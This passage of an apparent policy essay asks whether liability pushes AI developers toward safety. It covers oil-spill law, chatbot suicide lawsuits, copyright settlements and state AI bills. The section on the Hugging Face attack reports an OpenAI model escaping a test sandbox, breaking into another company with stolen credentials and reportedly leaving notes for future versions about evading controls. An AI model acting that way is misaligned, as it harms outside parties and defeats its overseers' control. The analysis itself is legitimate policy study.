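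Individual cases give mixed evidence about company size and safety. After Exxon abandoned the Blackbeard well, a much smaller company, McMoRan, took it over and drilled deeper without a blowout. In 2012 an explosion killed three workers on a platform owned by Black Elk Energy, a small company that had bought many old platforms and went bankrupt three years later. The first case is consistent with small companies accepting risks that large ones refuse, and the second with small companies taking less care, but neither can establish how common this is. Macondo also shows that a company able to pay for the damage may still not be careful.

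Opponents of a higher cap warned that it would drive small companies out. The maritime lawyer Vincent Foley told senators that small and medium-sized operators would be unable to buy the necessary insurance (*Partner Vincent Foley Provides Congressional Testimony on Oil Pollution Liability*, 2010). An insurance industry representative testified that insurers could not raise even $10 billion of cover. Three months later, the reinsurer Munich Re proposed a policy offering $10 billion to $20 billion for each rig. The industry's warnings about what it can insure therefore deserve some skepticism, although $20 billion would have covered less than a third of BP's cost.

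Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) proposed making a company strictly liable for damage up to the amount it and its insurers could pay, and charging it an annual tax equal to the expected cost of any damage above that amount. The tax resembles Trout's proposed fee on large AI training runs and depends on the same kind of estimate. At Macondo, a tax based on the official model would have been far too low.

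### What tanker spills add

The Oil Pollution Act also covers tankers. Tanker spills of more than seven tonnes fell from about 45 a year worldwide in the 1980s to about six a year in the 2010s, according to the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, an industry body. The Act greatly increased tanker owners' liability, but it also required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out most single-hulled ones between 1995 and 2015.

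Before the Act, federal law generally limited a tanker owner's liability for cleanup to $150 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's size. The Act raised the limit to $1,200 and added liability for damages. In 2006 Congress raised it to $3,000 for single-hulled tankers and $1,900 for double-hulled ones. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million, and then to $300 million with a single hull or $190 million with a double hull. Tanker owners also had to prove they could pay up to the limit, which made it harder for them than for offshore drillers to escape liability by having few assets.

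Double hulls account for part of the improvement. The economists Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62 percent in tanker accidents and 20 percent in barge accidents. But fewer ships also ran aground or collided, and a second hull doesn't prevent either kind of accident. Better navigation, inspections and training contributed to that decline, and liability may have encouraged owners to invest in them.

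Spills in American waters fell soon after 1990, when most tankers still had single hulls, which gives some support to the idea that liability helped. In 1998 a National Research Council committee attributed some of the early decline to owners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, along with stricter inspections. But spills were already falling worldwide before the Act, and they kept falling in countries with much lower limits on liability. The tanker record is therefore consistent with liability having reduced spills, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of the double-hull rule and other changes.

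### The cap and offshore safety since 2010

In 2010 Senator Robert Menendez proposed raising the offshore cap to $10 billion. A Senate committee voted to remove it altogether (Snow, *Senate panel removes spill liability cap, passes Menendez bill*), but the bill never became law. The following January the National Commission asked Congress to lift the cap (Los Angeles Times, *Oil spill panel calls for sweeping changes*, 2011), but Congress left it in place.

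Regulators have since raised the cap only for inflation. The first adjustment since the Act passed raised it to about $134 million in January 2015 (Reuters Events, *BOEM nearly doubles damage liability limit for offshore spills*). It rose to $137.7 million in 2018, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) then raised it to $167.8 million, which is about the same in real terms as the 1990 limit.

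Safety rules changed much more than the liability cap did. The government replaced the Minerals Management Service, made negative-pressure tests compulsory and required operators to adopt safety management systems. Oil companies also built equipment to cap a deepwater blowout quickly. These changes would make it hard to credit any improvement in safety to liability, even if Congress had raised the cap.

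The Gulf has had no comparable blowout since 2010, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. If the risk had stayed at one such disaster every 50 years, the chance of 16 years without another would still be about 72 percent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that counting major spills can't show whether a safety policy works, and recommend that outside inspectors monitor companies' safety practices directly.

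## How AI developers have reacted to lawsuits and liability bills

Most of the lawsuits that preceded a safety change at an AI developer coincided with bad press and a government inquiry, so the effect of liability is hard to isolate. The same problem arose after Deepwater Horizon, when courts, regulators and investors all pressed the oil companies at once. The order of events can rule out some explanations, but it seldom proves that liability caused a change. Better evidence would be a company's internal documents, a change that followed a little-noticed court ruling, or a difference between companies that faced the same publicity but not the same lawsuits.

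### Character.AI and its limits on minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company announced new protections the same day, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide hotline. Two more families sued that December, and three days later the company announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. It had almost certainly started work on that model before the December filing. The lawsuits may have sped up the work, or only prompted the company to publicize it.

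The biggest change came a year later. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, leaving them only one-time stories and videos. By its own count, minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up some business. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the lawsuits.

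Regulators and politicians were putting pressure on Character.AI. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), Senate Democrats had begun examining the company's safety practices earlier in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California passed a law on them in October, and two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. But more families had sued in September.

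A May 2025 court ruling is a better test. A federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's main claims, which sharply raised the chance that the company would have to pay. If expected damages were the main influence, the company should have tightened its rules soon afterwards. Instead, its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that summer that its content filters were too overbearing, and the company kept open-ended chat for teenagers until pressure from regulators grew. This is some evidence against liability as the main cause, although a company can need months to agree on a change that drives away customers.

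Character.AI settled five of the cases, including Garcia's, in January 2026 and went bankrupt nine months later. Messages in which its managers weighed the cost of future claims from teenagers' families would show that liability mattered, as would a draft of the ban written before the regulators' inquiries.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the protections for teenagers

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had given Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI published a response the same day, saying that recent cases of users in crisis weighed heavily on it. It admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would introduce parental controls.

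OpenAI launched the controls on September 29. In mid-September it also announced a system to estimate users' ages and give minors a more restricted version of ChatGPT. It began using the system widely in January 2026.

OpenAI began some of this work before the lawsuit, announcing break reminders and better detection of distress on August 4. But it launched the parental controls less than five weeks after promising them, so something in late August probably made them more urgent.

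The Raine lawsuit is only one possible reason for OpenAI's safety changes. The New York Times reported Adam Raine's death on the day his parents sued. A day earlier, 44 state attorneys general had warned 12 AI companies about child safety, according to PPC Land (2026). In early September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. They were still reviewing its plan to restructure, and trouble with that plan could have cost the company far more than any verdict in the Raine case. OpenAI announced its age checks on the day Adam's father testified in the Senate.

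However, OpenAI's potential liability went beyond one verdict. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in 10,000 of these cases led to a successful $10 million claim, OpenAI would owe $1.2 billion. The success rate and payout are invented, but they show that liability could justify a feature like parental controls even if families rarely won. The Raine complaint also showed other families that chat logs could support a case. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

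In October 2025, Meta also announced controls that would let parents block teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. The main pressure on Meta had come from Congress and a Reuters report about its chatbots' conversations with children, not from a bereaved family's lawsuit. The comparison is rough, but press and political pressure were apparently enough to produce a similar feature at Meta, so OpenAI might have introduced its controls without being sued.

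The threat of liability also existed before August 2025, but it may have had little effect. The Raines later alleged that OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's rules on discussing self-harm in the year before Adam's death to keep users engaged. If they prove this, it would suggest that a developer gives little weight to the risk of lawsuits until it faces its first serious one. OpenAI also did not become more cautious in every respect after the suit. Seven weeks later, Sam Altman said it would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions for adults. He said that OpenAI had reduced the mental health risks and that the restrictions made the product less enjoyable for many users.

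OpenAI's planning records could largely settle whether the lawsuit caused the company to release parental controls earlier. The lawsuit was the cause if OpenAI had scheduled the controls for 2026 and moved them forward on its lawyers' advice, but not if it moved the date after a call from an attorney general or a reporter.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

A copyright lawsuit against Anthropic shows how an AI developer behaves when the people it has wronged can easily prove their case, though copyright isn't a safety matter. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a library for training its models, and authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was lawful but keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

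The authors who sued Anthropic had few of the problems of proof that people harmed by a chatbot face. The books could be identified from lists of the downloaded files, and nobody doubted who had downloaded them. Copyright law also sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, so the authors didn't have to show what they had lost. For the roughly 482,000 works eventually covered, the total could have been from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic, which had just raised $13 billion from investors, settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls this the biggest copyright settlement in history.

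Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it had begun to change how it acquired books before it was sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had become less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, six months before the authors sued, it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project. It then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta over similar conduct in 2023, so Anthropic had reason to expect a similar suit.

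This is the clearest evidence that liability has changed a frontier developer's conduct, because the company's internal reason is in a court record. The potential liability was also large enough to change it. If buying and scanning a book cost $20 and liability for pirating it was $3,000, buying was cheaper than piracy as long as Anthropic saw more than a 0.7 percent chance of having to pay.

The change was incomplete, though. Anthropic kept the pirated files after it started buying books, and gave them up only when the settlement required it. The settlement didn't require it to withdraw any model. VandeHei and Allen report that music publishers and news organizations now want money too, so the payment hasn't ended Anthropic's disputes over data.

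Liability gives developers a weaker incentive to make models safe than to respect copyright. A developer could buy a legal substitute for a pirated book, but it can't buy a proven method of keeping an AI agent under control. It also knew almost exactly which books could lead to a claim, whereas nobody can list the future victims of an unsafe model. The copyright case suggests that developers respond to expected damages, and that how much they respond depends on how easily victims can prove their claims and how much compliance costs.

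### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's training pauses

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

In early August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack on Hugging Face. All were from Republican-led states, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) adds that they wanted any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. Legal pressure grew over the next three months, while OpenAI twice stopped and restarted some of its most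 advanced training.

| Date in 2026 | Legal pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | | Disclosed the attack, having restricted risky research runs |
| August 3–4 | Fifteen attorneys general demanded that it preserve records | |
| August 7 | | Paused work on its new model, Astra, that fell short of tighter security rules |
| August 18 | | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, with its largest run still on hold |
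| August 24 | Alabama issued a subpoena | |
| August 28 | | Restarted the largest run |
| September 20 | | Paused training of its most capable models |
| September 28 | Florida asked a judge to halt new models | Scrapped a planned release |
| October 1 | | Resumed training |
| October 14 | Eight states sued | |
| November 16 | California sued | |

OpenAI imposed its first restrictions before the attorneys general wrote. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately responded to the attack by pausing research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

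The company said it slowed down because of the attack and early evidence that Astra might be able to hack well-protected systems without human help. It didn't mention lawsuits. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's safety framework also called for stronger safeguards at that level of ability.

This timing doesn't rule out liability as a motive. Once one agent had escaped, OpenAI could no longer argue in court that it hadn't foreseen another escape, and a second escape might look reckless enough to justify punitive damages. Its legal exposure rose on the day of the attack, whether or not any official had written to it, and a good lawyer would have recommended much of what OpenAI did.

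The later dates are harder to reconcile with the idea that legal threats determined the pauses. Four days after Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*), the company restarted its largest run. The September pause began because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). That pause started eight days before Florida filed its request with the court, and OpenAI resumed training three days after the filing, while the request was still pending. In each case OpenAI seems to have waited for engineers to finish new safeguards, not for the legal danger to pass.

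OpenAI's decision to scrap the release is more ambiguous because it came at about the same time as Florida's request (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). OpenAI cited safety concerns, and it is unlikely to have cancelled a model over a motion filed that day.

The new safeguards were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing for investigating the attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million. The penalties California later sought could total as little as about $400,000, so they can't explain spending that much.

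Fear of liability for a very large attack could persuade OpenAI to pay for a safeguard. If an escaped agent did $10 billion of damage and OpenAI saw a 30 percent chance of having to pay for it, its expected liability would be $3 billion. A safeguard that cost $100 million would then pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the attack by about 3.3 percentage points. But OpenAI had other reasons to spend that money. Businesses won't give an agent access to their computers if they think it might break into someone else's, and an escaped model could also damage OpenAI's own systems.

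Politicians and AI company employees were also pressing for caution. Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). Many employees of frontier AI companies had signed the July letter on pacing AI development. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay without being required to, according to an official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

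Some observers suspected that the August pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, rather than a safety measure, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. But the timing was awkward for a publicity exercise, since investors were reportedly disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. OpenAI also reported measurable improvements. In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking nearby systems, its previous model tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

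Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, but they hadn't escaped a sandbox. Someone had accidentally given them internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies slowed some releases but only OpenAI paused some of its work. This difference fits a liability explanation, since OpenAI was the main target of the attorneys general. It fits the other explanations just as well, since OpenAI's incident was worse and Astra had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's own framework.

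The records that the attorneys general told OpenAI to keep may eventually provide better evidence, as DuPont's records did. Minutes from July and August 2026 could show whether OpenAI's leaders discussed damages before they stopped training, and whether anyone proposed a longer pause.

### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, feeds paranoia, and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing and of creating agents that hack other companies. The states want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, according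 to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

OpenAI made the most relevant product change before these lawsuits, when it introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may date from before ChatGPT for Teens launched.

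Earlier legal threats could still have encouraged OpenAI to build it. Florida had sued in June, partly over harm to children, and families had been suing for a year. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over its social media platforms, which would have shown OpenAI how much such claims could cost. The size of that settlement makes liability a more plausible cause here than in the Raine case. But OpenAI had been working on protections for teenagers since 2025, and parents, reporters and legislators also wanted them.

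OpenAI answered the states by defending its existing protections and promising to improve them. Unlike Character.AI, it didn't exclude teenagers from open-ended chat. Common Sense Media, which rates media for children, had urged it to limit ChatGPT to adults after finding that some of the teen protections didn't work as intended. Seven weeks is too short a time to conclude that the lawsuits failed. If OpenAI now fixes the specific faults the states describe while rivals leave similar faults alone, that would be good evidence that the lawsuits mattered.

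A settlement that requires safety measures would be even stronger evidence that litigation affects safety decisions. Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of its settlement with the states, so litigation clearly produced them. But the settlement obliges Meta to add these measures, whereas the precaution formula predicts that a company will take care voluntarily to avoid paying later.

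Many of the 2026 lawsuits ask mainly for court orders, which a judge could still grant if damages were capped. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in November to block further development of the most advanced models. California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's business practices. Even if such lawsuits made OpenAI more careful, it might have become more careful under a cap too.

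Some officials also have power over OpenAI that doesn't depend on damages. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice approved the company's restructuring in 2025 on certain conditions and served it with a subpoena a year later. So OpenAI has reason to cooperate with Delaware even if it never expects to pay the state anything.

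OpenAI has told several states that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The race model partly supports that complaint, since a developer that faces restrictions alone falls behind its rivals. But any defendant would also prefer to discuss industry-wide rules rather than its own conduct.

### Which safety decisions moved

Developers changed product features fastest. Character.AI and OpenAI each announced protections on the day a family sued it, and OpenAI delivered its parental controls within five weeks. Such features cost little compared with a frontier model, and they address a specific accusation, which helps a company with juries and reporters.

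After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated its test environments from the internet and monitored its models more closely during training, at greater cost. If a model escaped, a plaintiff could most easily blame the developer for failures in containment or monitoring.

The pace of development changed much less. OpenAI restarted its largest training run 38 days after disclosing the attack, and its September pause lasted 11 days. It kept Astra but limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. No developer has said that a lawsuit persuaded it to give up a model or a line of research. Even after the scrapped release, OpenAI was free to build a successor. So far, the record fits the earlier prediction that liability can influence safeguards much more easily than decisions about whether to build a model.

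It could also mean that the damages developers have faced in court so far are too small to affect their decisions. The families' cases concern a few deaths each, and the attack on Hugging Face did limited damage. Only a disaster or a court order halting development would show how a frontier developer behaves when its survival is at stake.

### SB 1047 and the companies' letters

Developers' lobbying is also evidence of which legal risks they will spend money and goodwill to avoid. The first major test was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state attorney general could have sued those that didn't.

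OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener that August. The company argued that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks from AI, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators removed the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. Instead, it wanted the law to hold developers liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this would give companies a reason to write good plans without the state dictating methods that might soon be out of date. Legislators adopted many of its suggestions, and in August the company wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29,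 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

Anthropic's letter is a rare case of a frontier developer arguing publicly that liability would make companies more careful. The argument also served the company's interest. A developer that expects never to cause a catastrophe would prefer penalties after one to inspections beforehand, and so would a developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it with or without a penalty.

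### Illinois SB 3444 and the liability shield

The dispute moved to Illinois on February 4, 2026, when State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which PPC Land describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

The harm also had to occur either because somebody used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model, acting without meaningful human involvement, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

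To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a risk report before releasing the model, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol had to cover testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, among other things, but the developer could redact trade secrets. A developer could also comply by accepting the European Union's rules for advanced models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The shield would have ended if Congress passed overlapping requirements.

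These terms would have removed liability where it seems most valuable under the precaution formula. A developer that carelessly let an agent do $900 million of damage could have owed the full amount, but could have owed nothing if the same carelessness did $1.1 billion of damage. A developer that carelessly used a good published protocol would have kept the shield unless a court found its conduct reckless. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Drexel law professor Anat Lior said that intent and recklessness are an unusual standard for highly dangerous activities. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible".

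The shield would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which was far too small, or to the suicides linked to chatbots. OpenAI would still have faced nearly every lawsuit described above.

OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, warned that inconsistent state laws would cause friction without making anyone much safer. A spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, saying that a transparency law shouldn't include a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

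Instead, Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report serious incidents. It would also make developers liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. This liability would probably have cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic requires its users to be adults while OpenAI seeks teenage users. Anthropic may have sincerely opposed the shield, but doing so also served its interests, because it markets itself to businesses and recruits as the careful alternative.

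In a poll of Illinois residents by the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, 90 percent opposed exempting AI companies from liability. By mid-April even Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief for developers. OpenAI, the best-known supporter of SB 3444, later gave up on the shield and backed a different Illinois bill, SB 315.

### What lobbying can and can't show

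OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is evidence against one sceptical argument, that developers ignore liability for catastrophes because they never expect to pay. If OpenAI's leaders had seen no chance of paying, the bill's liability shield would have been worth nothing to them, yet they supported it despite a good deal of bad publicity. But the bill had other attractions for OpenAI, including a single set of requirements that would give way to federal law. OpenAI's willingness to switch to SB 315 suggests that it did not consider the shield essential, or that it could see the shield had no chance of passing.

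A company that fought hard for a liability shield might not become less careful if it got one. Suppose two developers are like the one in the earlier example, each with $150 billion and a 30 percent chance of having to pay for a disaster. Each spends $100 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and each still expects to pay $225 million a year in damages on average. The first developer takes the precaution only to avoid liability, while the second would take it even without liability because its leaders don't want to hurt anyone.

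| Under a complete shield | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Saves in expected damages | $225 million a year | $225 million a year |
| Saves by dropping the precaution | $100 million a year | Nothing |
| Total gain from the shield | $325 million a year | $225 million a year |
| Risk of disaster | Doubles to 1% | Stays at 0.5% |

Both developers would willingly spend millions on lobbyists, so an outsider can't tell from lobbying alone which of them will become more dangerous. In the precaution formula, a company's gain from lower damages depends on its risk of an accident, while the effect on safety depends on how much its precautions would change. Lobbying is therefore some evidence of how much a company would gain, but almost none of how its safety would be affected.

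Anthropic's opposition to a liability shield is also hard to interpret. Anthropic might believe that liability makes its rivals more careful, or that its rivals would lose more from lawsuits than it would. A developer with a lower risk of disaster than its competitors gains less from a shield than they do, so it can oppose one purely out of self-interest.

Lobbying would be more informative if a company asked for a liability shield and disclosed which precautions it would drop or keep if it got one. A state law granting a shield would be even more informative, because researchers could compare how developers tested and released their models before and after it passed. But a law in one state would barely change the incentives of a company that people can still sue in the other 49.

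## When liability discourages safety research and candor

A developer that fears lawsuits can spend more on precaution, but it can also avoid creating evidence that its models are dangerous. In that case, higher damages would leave it knowing less about the risks of its models. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law in most respects, finds this effect especially disturbing because society relies on AI developers to discover the dangers of their technology.

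### How knowledge becomes evidence

Suppose a developer studies whether its chatbot deepens users' delusions, and finds that it does. The study would help a family prove that the chatbot harmed their relative, which is otherwise difficult. It would also prove that the company knew of the danger. If the company left the chatbot unchanged, a jury could find the company reckless and add punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that juries also tend to award more for pain and suffering when a company has behaved badly.

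A company can avoid creating evidence for plaintiffs by never running a safety study. If it runs one and the result is alarming, it has a reason not to investigate further, discuss the result in writing or publish it. Fear of bad publicity discourages such research even without lawsuits. For cars, chemicals and consumer products, federal regulators can counter these incentives by demanding tests or reports, but AI developers face much weaker requirements.

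The next table uses invented numbers. A chatbot is causing $1 billion in harm, which a cheap study would reveal. A $100 million fix would prevent four-fifths of the harm. The developer has a 5 percent chance of having to pay damages if it hasn't run the study and a 30 percent chance if it has. Punitive damages double the award if the developer knew of the problem and did nothing.

| What the developer does | Harm to users | Expected damages | Total cost to the developer |
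|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't study the problem | $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Studies it but doesn't fix it | $1 billion | $600 million | $600 million |
| Studies it and fixes it | $200 million | $60 million | $160 million |

The developer saves $110 million by not running the study, while its users suffer an extra $800 million of harm. It would gain from running the study only if its chance of having to pay without the study were above 16 percent.

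A $10 billion liability cap would not change any of these figures. A complete liability shield would remove the legal risk of running the study, but also the financial reason to pay for the fix. The developer might then learn more about the danger without acting on it.

### Reasons to keep looking

Courts can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about, so ignorance isn't a complete defense. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a leading asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their products and must test them. A developer that skipped an important test could lose a lawsuit on the same reasoning. The risk is greatest when other developers already run the test, since their results suggest what it would have found. The risk is low for dangers that nobody has studied, because the victim still has to show that a test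 would have prevented the injury.

Strict liability would reduce the reward for ignorance, since a company would have to pay whether or not it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan calls this a partial solution at most. Proof that the company knew could still lead to punitive damages. Evidence that the model caused the injury would also hurt the company more in court, because the victim would no longer have to prove carelessness.

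How strong that reply is depends on who has the evidence that the AI caused the harm. The victim of an agent that breaks into a computer may have logs of the attack, but if a chatbot slowly worsens the mental health of many users, the developer's own research may be the only way to detect the pattern. Strict liability would therefore do least to encourage research into slow, hidden harms.

Records of testing can also help a company in court. In the Raine case, OpenAI answered that it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o, the model involved, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. But the Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week so it could launch a day before Google, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Test records protect a company much better if it acted on the results. Developers therefore have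 more reason to look for problems they can fix than for ones they can't. Nobody yet has a reliable fix for the worst problems, such as a model that evades human control.

Candor sometimes reduces lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. The hospitals also had less to lose from candor than an AI developer might, because their patients already knew who had treated them.

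### Meta's research on teenagers

Court records from the lawsuits against Meta show in unusual detail how lawyers influenced safety research. *DC Judge Won't Let Meta Claw Back Discovery Docs* (Field, 2025) reports that in October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to modify their work on teenagers' mental health to limit liability. She wrote that the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

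Legal advice is normally confidential, but there is an exception for advice a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. Williams found probable cause to apply the exception, a lower standard than proof at trial. Meta disagreed and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

Other courts have not settled the matter. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the exception did not apply to some documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). An appeals court in Washington let Williams's decision stand in July, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Case Updates*). These rulings were about whether Meta could keep documents confidential, so they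 don't show whether the lawyers' advice made its products less safe.

The most worrying allegation came at a trial in August 2026, when the states suing Meta alleged that company lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, saw it. Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data* reports that they did so to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri testified that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026). If the states' account is right, the lawyers withheld data from the person best placed to act on it, which endangers users more directly than withholding it from the public.

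Meta may also have avoided some research. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes documents, made public in October 2026, in which the company rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. Liability wasn't necessarily the reason, since a company worried only about its reputation could make the same choice. A Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research private because a famous leak had shown how outsiders could misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

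The lawyers' advice didn't prevent Meta's multibillion-dollar settlement with the states, and it became evidence against the company. But cases like this show little about how often such advice protects a company, because one that never creates damaging records is less likely to be sued successfully.

### Lawyers and safety records in other industries

Other companies have behaved like DuPont, whose executives put off a study of PFOA until after someone sued. In 2006 a federal judge found that tobacco companies' lawyers had told scientists which research to undertake and which to avoid, and had vetted their papers. The companies also wanted to protect cigarette sales, so liability only partly explains their conduct.

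Computer security offers a closer parallel with AI. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people about how companies respond to data breaches. Lawyers often hired the investigators so that the findings would stay confidential. Many lawyers told the investigators not to recommend security improvements in writing, or limited who inside the hacked company could see the findings. This could keep the company from learning how to prevent the next attack. Interviews can't establish how common these practices are. An AI developer investigating an escaped agent would face much the same choice between putting recommendations in writing and keeping the findings confidential.

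### Signs of caution at AI developers

VandeHei and Allen predict that AI companies' lawyers will push to tone down public warnings, because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has cancelled a safety study, or put one under its lawyers' control, because it feared a lawsuit. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such a change, since they can't tell when a report was never written.

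OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against the view that liability discourages candor. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published a detailed report in late August, after fifteen attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. OpenAI also published how often its previous model had tried to attack nearby systems in tests, though the comparison made Astra look much safer.

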